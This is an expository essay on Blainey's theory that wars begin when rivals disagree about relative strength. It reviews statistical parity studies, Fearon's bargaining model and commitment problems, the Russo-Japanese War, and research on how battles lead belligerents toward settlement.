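The capability ratio is one state's share of the two states' combined score. A ratio near one half means parity, and a ratio near one means that one state has almost all the resources. The index does not measure what any government believed.

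In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), one of the most influential of these studies, Stuart Bremer examined several conditions together in all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, about 200,000 yearly observations. War was more likely to begin when neither state had overwhelming preponderance, which he set at a power ratio of more than ten to one. Blainey and Organski would both expect this. But in Bremer's ranking by importance, the lack of overwhelming preponderance came only fifth, behind a shared border or close proximity, the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy and the lack of a democracy in the pair. The result is also better evidence about very unequal pairs than about equal ones, because a pair with a ratio of five to one is far from parity but falls in the same category as an equal pair.

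William Moul's *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers* (2003) examines cases closer to the ones Blainey cared about. Moul looked at great powers that already had a dispute with each other between 1816 and 1989, and found that war was more likely if they were roughly equal. Because his comparison includes disputes that ended without war, it meets the objection about missing crises better than a survey of wars can. It also leaves out pairs with nothing to fight about, such as Bolivia and Denmark. But the sample is small, since great powers fought each other only about ten times in those years, and a different reading of two or three wars could change the result.

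In *Information, Power, and War* (2003), William Reed connected this kind of finding with what governments know. He argued that uncertainty about relative strength is greatest near parity, so a government is more likely to demand something its rival will refuse. He found that militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars, were more likely near parity, as his argument implied. Reed inferred uncertainty from how evenly matched the two states were rather than observing it directly.

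Håvard Hegre complicated the pattern in *Gravitating toward War* (2008). He argued that larger and more powerful countries have more ability and incentive to fight, even if preponderance does reduce the risk. Two great powers can have the same capability ratio as two tiny states, but the great powers can reach more places and have more interests to quarrel over. Researchers who ignore size may therefore attribute wars to parity when they happened because both states were large.

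Distance creates a similar difficulty. An army gets weaker the farther it operates from home, which researchers call the loss-of-strength gradient, so two states with equal overall capabilities may be very unequal where they would fight. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticises earlier studies for overlooking this, and reports that scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off militarised disputes. The evidence that imbalance reduces conflict seems strongest for overwhelming imbalances and full-scale wars, and is much less clear for moderate imbalances and lesser disputes.

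### Why parity is a poor measure of disagreement

Rivals are more likely to disagree near parity because a small error about their forces can change which of them a government expects to win. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a state with a share *s* of the two sides' combined forces has a chance of winning of *s*³ / (*s*³ + (1 − *s*)³), and that each government overestimates its own share by five percentage points. If the true shares are equal, each government believes it has 55 per cent of the forces and therefore a 65 per cent chance of winning. Their expectations add up to about 129 per cent. If the true shares are 80 and 20 per cent, the same error produces almost no disagreement, because the stronger government puts its chance at 99 per cent and the weaker at 4 per cent, which add up to only 103.

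The example works only if errors are equally small at every level of strength, and states have made many large ones. In 1938 the Polish vice-minister for war said that Poland was certainly superior to Germany and called the German armed forces "one big bluff". Polish officials thought Poland alone could hold off Germany for six months. In 1939 Soviet leaders expected to defeat Finland in days, and warned advance units not to cross the Swedish border by mistake. The Finns stopped the advance near its start and fought through the winter. Van Evera reports both cases, and a capability ratio would have shown a large imbalance in each.

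Confidence can also change within a week, much faster than a capability ratio does. France and Germany were no closer to parity in August 1914 than in June. A new ally, a mutiny or a new commander can change what both governments expect without changing the figures for steel and population. The index omits several influences on Blainey's list, such as memories of the last war and the personality of leaders.

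Even a perfect correlation between parity and war would not show that disagreement caused the wars. Parity might instead lead to war because it gives a dissatisfied challenger its chance, as Organski would say, or because governments find it unbearable to give in to an equal, as Vasquez would say. Only direct evidence of what governments believed, in peaceful crises as well as wars, could distinguish these explanations.

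### Resources and results

In *Wealth and Power*, Mearsheimer defines power as the material assets a state controls, such as armoured divisions and nuclear weapons. He argues that Blainey is wrong to think there would be no war if states could measure the balance of power accurately, because weaker states sometimes defeat stronger ones through better strategy, greater resolve or luck with the weather. A weaker state may therefore sensibly decide to fight.

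Mearsheimer's main example is Napoleon's invasion of Russia in June 1812. The French forces at the front outnumbered the Russian armies by 449,000 to 211,000, and he considers them better soldiers too. The Russians retreated towards Moscow and burned what they left behind. Rain, heat, disease and desertion weakened the French army as it advanced, and winter weakened it further during the retreat. By January 1813 Napoleon had only 93,000 men left to fight the Russians, who had not won a major battle. Similarly, in 1940 the German army defeated British and French armies of about the same size and strength because it had a better strategy. North Vietnam later outlasted a far more powerful United States.

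Much of this criticism does not apply to Blainey, who did not equate relative strength with material assets and whose list of influences goes well beyond them. Mearsheimer's examples support Blainey here, because if the side with more divisions always won, governments could count divisions and would have little to disagree about. Since strategy and resolve also matter, and an enemy can hide or misjudge them, two governments can look at the same divisions and reach opposite conclusions about who would win.

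They count more heavily against Blainey's claim that war is the most reliable and objective test of power. If bad weather and disease helped to destroy Napoleon's army, the result of 1812 was partly an accident of that year, and a second invasion might have gone differently. Mearsheimer adds that anyone who defines power by results must conclude that Russia was more powerful than France in 1812, which he finds implausible. Such a definition also makes it circular to explain the result by power. Both sides know who won when a war ends, but they may not be justified in expecting the same result next time. For Blainey's argument, it may be enough that both do expect it.

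Mearsheimer's warning applies more strongly to the statistical studies, which do measure material resources. The usual figures can mislead even as a count of resources. Mearsheimer points out that Britain and Russia had similar total output for much of the nineteenth century, but Russian peasants ate much of what they produced, so the Russian government had far less to spend on an army. According to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed a measure in 2020 that deals with this problem by subtracting from a country's output the minimum it needs to keep its people alive.

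Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts who prevails in militarised disputes and found it "barely better than random guessing". They then applied machine learning, in which a computer program searches past cases for patterns, to the same underlying data. The resulting measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, estimates how a dispute between two particular states would turn out. It predicted outcomes roughly ten times as well as the capability ratio, so the resource figures evidently contain useful information that is lost in a simple ratio. But because the ratio improved so little on guessing, a tenfold gain can still leave many disputes unpredicted.

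The result casts doubt on decades of research that used the ratio. If the ratio hardly predicts who would win, two states near one half on the scale may not be evenly matched in any sense their governments would recognise. The new score suits the question better because it estimates how two states would fare against each other. But researchers made that estimate with data from many later disputes, which no cabinet of 1870 or 1914 had, and it does not record what either government thought.

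Carroll and Kenkel also used their score to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and three colleagues of how power and benefits affect conflict, and reached a different conclusion. They found, according to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, that conflict is most likely when the state with fewer benefits has a preponderance of power. This counts against the simple rule that preponderance keeps the peace. A strong state that is unhappy with its share has both a reason to demand more and the means to take it. Blainey could answer that a weaker state that recognises the imbalance will give in, so there will be a threat but no war, and that the data would still count the threat as a militarised dispute. His answer would hold only if the weaker state could give up enough to satisfy the stronger one, and could trust it not to demand more later.

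## Fearon's revision of 1995: why disagreement alone does not explain war

Blainey argued that rival governments settle their disputes when they agree about who would win a war, and fight when they disagree. He left largely unexplained why agreement should be enough to produce a settlement, and why governments that disagree do not compare what they know before fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a simple bargaining model to work through both questions. He concluded that a disagreement about relative strength can cause a war but must itself be explained, and that wars can also start without such a disagreement.

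Fearon began with the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. Whatever terms they end up with, both would have done better to agree on those terms beforehand. Historians often explain a war by showing that each government expected to gain more than it would lose. In Fearon's view, that explains why a government preferred war to the status quo, but not why the two governments failed to reach a settlement that both would have preferred to war. He accepted that some leaders are irrational, and that others gain from wars while their people suffer the losses. But he first wanted to explain how two rational governments, each acting for its whole country, could end up fighting.

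### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 to each, such as the revenue of a province, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side bears its own costs. Let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of A and B. On average, a war would give A 100*p* − *a* and B 100(1 − *p*) − *b*. So A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 100*p* − *a*, and B will accept any settlement that gives A no more than 100*p* + *b*. Both sides prefer any division between those limits to war. These divisions make up the bargaining range, whose width is normally *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war.

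In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

The position of the range depends on relative strength, and its width depends on the costs of war. With costs of 20 each, the range runs from 30 to 70 for A if its chance of winning is 50 per cent, and from 60 to 100 if its chance is 80 per cent, so the width is the same in both cases. In this model, parity is no more dangerous than preponderance as long as both governments know the odds.

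Slantchev points out that in this model even a state certain to lose a war can keep something, because its enemy would rather make a small concession than fight. If the stronger side is sure to win a prize worth 100 but would lose 20 by fighting, it should be willing to settle for 80.

A strong state with a small share of the benefits is a potential aggressor, as Carroll and Kenkel's results suggested. Suppose A holds only 20 of the 100 but would win a war with 80 per cent probability, again at a cost of 20. A expects 60 from fighting, so it will not accept 20. But B expects nothing from a war, so it should be willing to give A another 40. Slantchev shows that in this model at most one side can prefer war to the existing division, and the other side always does better by conceding enough to satisfy it, so the border moves without a war.

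Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability of victory, even if the governments do not know it. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling, so they would take a guaranteed half of the stake over an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thought this was true of most leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. The third is that the two sides can divide what is in dispute.

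The third assumption, that the disputed issue can be divided, looks the weakest, since two princes cannot both sit on one throne. Fearon answered that states can usually pay each other or bring in other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done for construction contracts, or take turns. The rival candidates for the Spanish throne in 1870 could in principle have alternated, but this would have broken so many conventions that Spain could not have made it work. Fearon therefore thought that domestic politics, rather than the issue itself, usually makes an issue indivisible.

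### How much disagreement it takes

If the two governments disagree about the odds, A might put its own chance of winning at 70 per cent and B might put its own at 60 per cent. Each subtracts its costs of fighting from that figure and refuses any settlement worth less to it than the result.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
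| 10 | 60 | 50 | 110 | None |
| 15 | 55 | 45 | 100 | Only 55 for A and 45 for B |
| 20 | 50 | 40 | 90 | Any division that gives A between 50 and 60 |

The estimates add up to 1.3, so on a stake of 100 the two governments together expect to win 30 more than there is. If their combined costs are 20, no division can satisfy them both, but if the costs are 40, they can still agree, although both are too confident. In general, no settlement exists when the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances exceeds 1 by more than their combined costs, measured as a share of the stake.

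This rule makes Blainey's thesis more precise because it shows that the same disagreement may be harmless in one dispute and cause a war in another. It also explains why the belief in a short war mattered so much in 1914. That belief lowered the expected costs of fighting, which left a bargaining range so narrow that a modest disagreement about who would win could remove it. If a war would cost the two sides more than the whole stake, no amount of optimism could make both prefer it to a settlement. Even if both governments were certain of victory, their expected winnings would total only twice the stake, and subtracting the costs would leave less than the stake they could divide peacefully.

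Slantchev divides the disagreement into two parts: how far the governments differ about some unknown fact, and how much that fact would affect the war. Suppose A has a new weapon, and has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it works and a 40 per cent chance if it fails. A is 90 per cent sure that it works, and B only 20 per cent. They differ by 70 percentage points about the weapon, and the weapon changes the odds by 40 points, so their expectations conflict by 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent of the stake. If the weapon changed the odds by only 10 points, the conflict would be 7 per cent of the stake, and the costs of war would probably outweigh it. An untested technology that might prove decisive is therefore especially dangerous.

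### Why rivals do not share what they know

Fearon agreed with Blainey that conflicting expectations can eliminate the bargaining range, but objected that Blainey attributed those expectations to irrationality. Blainey wrote of "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and blamed nationalism, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Many scholars had nonetheless treated Blainey's thesis as an account of how rational governments come to fight.

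Fearon considered three ways governments might reach conflicting estimates. Emotion may bias their judgment, as when leaders believe that their own soldiers are braver than the enemy's. War is also so complicated that two competent staffs may study the same tactics and weapons and predict different results. Finally, each government may have private information, meaning knowledge of its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. He argued that only private information could cause two fully rational governments to disagree, since they would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Later critics disputed this premise.

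But private information is not a complete explanation either. A government that has military secrets knows that its rival has them too, so it should be cautious about its own estimate of relative strength. Fearon therefore asked what stops the two governments from revealing what they know, since they could then work out a common estimate and find a settlement within the bargaining range.

Fearon argued that each government wants to avoid war but also wants the best terms it can get, and being honest about its strength may get it worse terms. A weak government does better if its rival thinks it is strong, and a strong one may want to hide its strength until it attacks.

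The same problem arises when a government hides how much it is willing to suffer. Suppose A and B agree that each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war over a stake of 100. The war would cost A 10 and B either 10 or 40, and A considers B's two possible costs equally likely. If A demands 60, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept if its costs are 40 and fight if they are 10. The larger demand brings A 90 half the time and a war worth 40 the other half, which averages 65. That is better than a certain 60, so A takes the risk. The chance of war is then 50 per cent, even though the two states agree exactly about their relative strength.

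Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A government that offers more is less likely to fight, but gives away more if its rival would have settled for less. Fearon concluded that Blainey was wrong to make disagreement about relative strength a necessary condition for war. The objection holds if relative strength means the odds of winning, but it is weaker against Blainey's wider notion of bargaining power, which also covered predictions about whether a rival wanted war.

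In the example, A cannot learn what a war would cost B by asking, because B will answer 10 whatever the truth is. If B's costs are really 40 and A believes the lie, A will demand only 60, and B will keep 40 instead of 10. A knows this, so it ignores the answer. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind, costless announcements generally do not change the risk of war.

To be believed, a government has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would not dare to do. It can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign an alliance, support forces in another country or make a public commitment that would hurt its leaders politically if they broke it. But many of these actions are convincing because they make war more likely, so a government trying to prove that it would fight may run a real risk of a war it does not want.

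Fearon used July 1914 as an example. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Jagow had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany supported Austria-Hungary so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking directly what Britain would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Grey may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more firmly, and by then it was harder for Austria-Hungary or Germany to back down.

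Bethmann concealed a policy, but a government can also conceal an army, as China's did in 1950. American-led forces had driven the North Koreans out of South Korea, and before invading the North the United States tried to find out whether China would intervene. As Slantchev recounts, American aircraft looked for troop movements, intelligence officers looked for signs of war preparations in Beijing, and allied governments passed on what they had heard. None found convincing evidence that China would fight, so the Americans invaded. But China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them only at night.

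Slantchev thinks it fairly clear that the Americans would have stayed out of North Korea if they had known about the Chinese troops. But China had no air force to protect those troops, and if it had revealed them, the Americans might have bombed them instead of retreating. China chose to keep the advantage of surprise, even though this made war almost certain. Blainey treated an enemy's overconfidence mainly as a delusion, but in Korea the Chinese had reason to encourage it.

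Still, the evidence for private information about strength has a gap. If rational governments learned about each other's armies through bargaining, a rival's refusal to back down should make them less confident of victory, and their records should show this. Fearon admitted that he did not know of one clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their opinion of how willing an opponent was to fight. He thought this might mean that limited reasoning is a more important cause of disagreements about strength than military secrets are. That brings him closer to Blainey than his criticism at first suggests, because although secrets make an honest exchange of estimates difficult, psychology may explain why governments pay so little attention to the evidence they do have.

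### The commitment problem

Fearon's second cause of war, the commitment problem, operates even when neither government has any secrets. Both sides prefer a settlement to war, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. No court or police force can make a state honour its treaties, so the other side can rely on a promise only if the state will still have reason to keep it.

The problem is most serious when power is shifting. Suppose the stake is worth 100 in each of two years, a war costs each side 10, and whoever wins a war in the first year has the stake for both. The declining side has a 60 per cent chance of winning now but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year. Both governments know this. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of 200, minus its costs of 10, or 110. If it keeps the peace, the rising side can give it at most 100 this year. Next year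 the declining side's expected winnings from a war would be 10, only enough to cover its costs, so the rising side could take the whole stake without a fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining side, so it attacks now.

A different bargain would leave both sides better off than a war now. If the declining side received 60 each year and the rising side 40, their totals would be 120 and 80, whereas a war now is worth 110 and 70 to them. But in the second year the rising side could expect 80 from a war, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 40. The declining side can foresee this, and the rising side can do nothing today to make a promise to accept 40 believable.

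This result depends partly on how well the declining side could bargain later, since in Fearon's model the rising side can present its demands as final. A stubborn declining side might hold out for as much as 20 in the second year, because a war would leave the rising side that much worse off than taking everything peacefully. Peace would then be worth up to 120 to the declining side, and it would do better not to attack. But if its present chance of winning were 70 per cent, fighting now would be worth 130, more than peace could bring even with the most successful bargaining in the second year.

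In Fearon's general version, the dispute continues indefinitely. The stake is worth 1 in every period, and governments value each period at a fraction *d* of the one before. If the rising side's chance of winning is about to go from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the declining side attacks when

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c* × (1 − *d*)²

where *c* is the declining side's cost of fighting. For example, let *d* be 0.9 and let a war cost the declining side as much as the entire stake for one year. A rise in the rival's chance of winning from 40 to 46 per cent is then enough to bring on an attack. Real governments put up with shifts of that size all the time. The threshold is so low partly because the model gives the winner everything for ever, which few wars do.

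Political scientists call an attack of this kind a preventive war. Fearon thought the declining state had more reason to fear the peace it would later have to accept than a later attack by its rival, which is the usual explanation for such wars. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have promised restraint, but there was little point in proposing this because nobody could have enforced the promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon did not think it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

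Fearon disagreed with Blainey most clearly about preventive war. Before such a war, the two governments may agree about their relative strength today and about what it will be in ten years, and their agreement about the future is part of what causes the attack. Fearon's argument also gives Organski's theory a mechanism it had lacked. But Organski expected the rising challenger to start the war, while in Fearon's model the rising state wants to wait and the declining state has the reason to strike.

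A rising state may be able to prevent a preventive attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interpreted the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, in this way. Territory is easier to hand over than a growing population. But according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that shifts large and fast enough to threaten war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, and hardly ever from uneven economic growth. Japan and West Germany grew rapidly compared with the United States in the 1980s but chose not to turn their wealth into powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons. If a state can choose whether power will shift, its rivals can negotiate with it over that choice, provided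 they can check what it is building.

Concessions can also create a commitment problem when the thing conceded is a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Van Evera cited the war that followed as an example of the Soviet leaders' absurd confidence, but the Finns' distrust was also a cause. A more accurate Soviet estimate might have prevented the invasion, but it would not have made Stalin's promises more reliable.

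A third kind of commitment problem comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the stake is 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, but whichever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Attacking is then worth 55 to each side. They would need 110 between them to leave each other alone, but there is only 100. If the attacker's chance were 55 per cent, each would need only 45, and any division between 45 and 55 would keep the peace. The arithmetic is the same as for mutual optimism, but here neither government is mistaken about anything. Fearon doubted that this advantage alone had caused many wars, since the governments of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons before that July. He thought it more likely to narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

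Powell considered commitment problems more important than most earlier work had allowed. He argued that explanations based on private information give an odd reading of some historical cases and don't explain long wars well. He also thought that disputes over indivisible things were really commitment problems. For instance, two states could draw lots for a holy city, giving each the same chance of getting it as a war would, without the destruction. But the loser could still go to war and might have good reason to.

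### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about relative strength is the Russo-Japanese War. Russia and Japan competed for influence in Korea and Manchuria, and exchanged proposals in 1903. The Russians made no real concessions, and in February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. Japan won the war the following year.

Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese were much less confident. On 4 February, at the imperial council that decided on war, the chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50 per cent if the attack began immediately. The navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its odds. If "almost certainly" meant 90 per cent, the two sides' estimates added up to 140 per cent, although only the Russians were optimistic in any ordinary sense.

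Fearon argued that this disagreement arose largely from private information. Japan had a far better intelligence service, which gave its planners a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Japan also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own largely untested army. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's recent ally, had a good idea of this improvement. The tsar and his advisers did not want a war, which they saw as a costly distraction from Europe. But they refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack and would have to settle for less.

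Japan could not easily have corrected the Russians' mistake. They had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the advantage the plan depended on. Fearon noted that almost all historians who had studied the case closely thought Japan was willing to compromise if Russia would. This supports his reading because it suggests that a better-informed Russian government could have avoided the war by offering more.

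The case is also one of the better ones for Blainey. The evidence comes from both governments, predates the fighting, and directly connects the Russians' confidence with their refusal to bargain. It is less clear that secrecy was the main reason for that confidence. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, wrote that many Russians had a "derisory" view of the Japanese army, though he allowed that Japanese secrecy may have contributed to it. But contempt for an enemy is the kind of mood Blainey had in mind, and the Russians kept their opinion even as Japan kept pressing its demands, which should have made a rational government wonder what it didn't know.

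Philip Streich and Jack Levy later re-examined the case using the bargaining model in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*. Commitment is worth considering as well as information, because the Japanese chief of staff's estimate of 50 per cent depended on attacking at once. Once Russia closed the last gap in the Trans-Siberian Railway, around Lake Baikal, it could send troops east much faster. A Russian promise to respect Japan's position in Korea would then have been easier to break. Russia had also agreed in 1902 to withdraw its troops from Manchuria in stages, but had stopped before finishing.

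If private information was the main cause of the Russo-Japanese War, Russia would have made an acceptable offer once it understood how strong Japan was, and Japan would have taken it. If the commitment problem was the main cause, Japan would have attacked despite a good offer, because it could not count on Russia to keep its word after the railway was complete. Japan's long negotiations in 1903 suggest that its leaders thought some Russian promises were worth having. But they expected Russia to grow stronger, which gave them a reason not to wait for it to change its mind. Disagreement about strength explains Japan's timing less well than it explains Russia's refusal to concede.

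### Testing the two causes in the laboratory

Experimenters can change one condition of a bargaining game while holding the others fixed, which historians cannot do with past wars. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) used laboratory experiments designed to separate the effects of private information and the commitment problem. Conflict became much more frequent when participants faced a commitment problem. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference.

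The experiments support Fearon's claim that people may fight even when they agree about their relative strength. They are weaker evidence against private information as a cause of war, because the comparison applies to situations where a shift in power already gives one side a strong reason to attack. Private information could still matter a great deal between rivals whose relative strength is stable. The experiments also leave out much of what Blainey thought made governments overconfident, such as nationalism, fading memories of the last war and advisers who tell a leader what he wants to hear.

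## How fighting settles the question, and why some wars outlast it

In February 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. By the end of May 1905 the Japanese had taken Port Arthur, driven the main Russian army out of Mukden and destroyed the fleet Russia had sent from the Baltic. In August the two governments sent negotiators to Portsmouth, New Hampshire. In the treaty they signed the following month, Russia accepted Japan's predominance in Korea and gave up the southern half of Sakhalin and its lease on Port Arthur.

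Blainey held that wars end when fighting has brought the enemies to agree about their relative strength. He called the experience of fighting the "stinging ice of reality", a phrase that Slantchev quotes in his lecture notes. Political scientists call this process of coming to agree convergence. The introduction to *Words of War*, a 2025 book about wartime negotiations, includes Russia's defeats by Japan among its examples. But both governments may have made peace because they could no longer sustain the war, whatever they had learned about their relative strength. Revolution had broken out in Russia in January 1905, and Japan was running short of money and trained officers.

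### Learning from battles and from refused offers

In Fearon's model, a war is a single gamble that one side wins outright. From about 2000, political scientists built models in which the two sides fight one battle at a time and can settle after any of them. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that fighting gives governments information they cannot get from bargaining alone. Battles provide this information because a government that lies about the quality of its army still cannot fake a victory.

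Governments also learn from the offers their enemies refuse, a process called screening. In Powell's 2004 model, a government that does not know its enemy's strength makes all the offers. It begins with a small one that only a weak enemy would accept. Refusing may lead to another battle, which either side might not survive, and a weak enemy has more to fear from that than a strong one. An enemy that refuses is therefore probably stronger than the government had thought, and the next offer is larger. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model has a similar sequence of offers, but each battle also uses up limited resources, so fighting changes the two sides' strength as well as revealing it.

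Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, let both sides make offers. In his model, two states fight over a fixed number of military objectives, with one battle after each refused offer, and a state that takes every objective imposes its own terms. The first state does not know whether its enemy is weak, moderately strong or very strong. Slantchev worked out how the war would go if both states were patient:

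1. The first state makes an offer that only a weak enemy accepts.
2. If the enemy refuses, they fight a battle. A moderately strong enemy then proposes terms that the first state accepts, while a very strong one demands something it knows the first state will reject.
3. After a second battle, the first state offers enough to satisfy even a very strong enemy, and the war ends.

The very strong enemy makes its unreasonable demand because a reasonable one would get it only the terms due to a moderately strong state. It accepts the losses of another battle to show that it is stronger than that. A weak enemy benefits from the first state's uncertainty, because it gets a better offer than it would if the first state knew how weak it was.

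Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in how he had calculated the first state's beliefs, so the exact timetable of two battles is doubtful. The reasoning about refused offers is safer, because Powell's model and Filson and Werner's also depend on it.

Slantchev thought Wagner had exaggerated the importance of battles. Luck affects who wins a battle, and observers often disagree about what the result means, whereas a government refuses an offer deliberately, knowing what it will lose by refusing. He admitted that offers reveal so much in his model partly because he required each side to make a counteroffer when it rejected an offer. Real governments often refuse to negotiate until the fighting stops, perhaps because their proposals would reveal too much.

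### Five defeats in a row

The arithmetic of learning from battles is simple. Suppose a strong state wins each battle with probability 2/3 and a weak one with probability 1/3. Government A is 80 per cent sure that its state is strong, but its rival B puts the probability at only 30 per cent. (Whether two rational governments could start so far apart is disputed.) Each time A loses, both governments apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

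new odds that A is strong = old odds × (chance of losing if strong ÷ chance of losing if weak)

A strong state loses each battle with probability 1/3 and a weak one with probability 2/3, so each defeat halves the odds that the losing state is strong. If the odds that A is strong begin at 4 to 1, three defeats reduce them to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 per cent.

To see when peace becomes possible, suppose also that A has an 80 per cent chance of winning the whole war if it is strong and a 20 per cent chance if it is weak, regardless of how many battles each side has won so far. Those chances are 60 points apart, so if the two governments' estimates of the probability that A is strong differ by 50 points, their expectations of the war differ by 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent of the stake.

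| Battles A has lost | A's belief that it is strong | B's belief that A is strong | Gap, in points | Conflict, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 50 | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 49 | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 40 | 24% |
| 3 | 33% | 5% | 28 | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 17 | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 1% | 10 | 6% |

If fighting on would cost each side 10 per cent of the stake, they can settle once the conflict is below 20 per cent, which happens after the third defeat. Before the war, A would have demanded at least 58 per cent of the stake, and B would have conceded at most 48. After three defeats, A will accept 30, and B will concede up to 33. B's best offer has shrunk because B has also learned from the fighting. Older writers on war thought that fighting made settlement harder because the winner keeps raising its demands, but in this example A lowers its demands by more than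 B raises its own.

The two governments make peace while they still disagree. A thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and B thinks A's chance is 23 per cent. Slantchev similarly argued that the two sides need only agree roughly on how likely each outcome is for a war to end, contrary to the common view that they must know who will win. He concluded that a government can stop fighting without expecting defeat and can start without expecting victory. A weak state may attack a much stronger one that slightly overrates its strength, since a short war could earn the weak state better terms than it deserves.

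The two sides learn very little from an indecisive campaign. If A loses two battles and wins one, the beliefs are the same as after a single defeat, and three battles have narrowed the gap by one point. Disagreement can even grow at first. If A had started 95 per cent sure of its strength, its first defeat would have lowered that to 90 per cent while B's estimate fell from 30 to 18, widening the gap from 65 points to 73. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, proved a related result for a state that is uncertain about its enemy's strength. Accurate learning from noisy evidence makes peace more likely in the very long run, but before then it can raise the risk of war.

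Both governments in the example also agree about what a defeat means. A government that blames its defeats on the weather or on traitors will hardly change its estimate of relative strength, however many battles it loses.

Past losses don't affect whether a settlement is worthwhile either, because only the losses from further fighting matter. Leventoğlu and Slantchev showed that rational enemies can therefore gradually lose more in a war than the stakes are worth, leaving both worse off than when they began.

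### Evidence from the battlefield

Most earlier statistical studies of how wars end used whole wars or years of war as their units. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, instead used 379 battles from a United States Army database of twentieth-century wars. He divided the wars into 35 pairs of enemies and counted each pair's last battle as the end of its war, so about 9 per cent of the battles were last battles.

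If enemies fight because they disagree about who would win a long war, each day of battle should make them more likely to settle. Ramsay found this only for the first 30 or 40 days of fighting. After that, wars became less likely to end, and after 250 to 300 days of battle the chance of an ending was lower than at the first battle. It rose steeply again only in the longest wars, when one side was probably exhausted. Ramsay took this as evidence for screening, in which some governments bluff their way into a war and get out quickly, while those still fighting months later are determined enough that they would have fought even with full information.

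That counts against Blainey's account of long wars, though less strongly than it may appear. If ten wars each had a 50 per cent chance of ending in any month and ten others each had a 10 per cent chance, the share of surviving wars that end would fall from 30 per cent in the first month to about 16 per cent in the fourth, even though no war had become harder to settle. When Ramsay allowed for differences between wars and decades, the pattern kept its shape but was weak enough to appear by chance about one time in nine. His data also leave out naval battles, including Tsushima, and mostly cover wars involving Western powers and Israel.

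Surprising battlefield results mattered less than military historians might expect. The most extreme upsets raised the chance that a war would end from about 8 to 25 per cent, but Ramsay could not rule out that they had no effect. The overall balance of wins and losses had a clearer influence. The chance of peace fell by about one percentage point for each extra battle by which the state that started the war was ahead, so attackers were more likely to stop when they were losing.

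Ramsay also found that wars were especially likely to end when the two sides had equal resources. He suggested that neither side could then hope to gain much from a long war. Blainey expected equal rivals to find agreement harder, but resources are a poor guide to who will win, so Ramsay's finding is weak evidence about rivals who knew they were evenly matched.

Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, covered far more wars by estimating when each participant's battle deaths occurred in every interstate war on the Correlates of War list. He found that governments were more likely to settle after more extensive fighting, and more likely to make concessions when their results had worsened. Brief bursts of intense fighting did not bring peace closer. These findings fit Blainey better than Ramsay's do, and agree with the worked example, in which a great deal changes after a run of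 defeats but very little after one.

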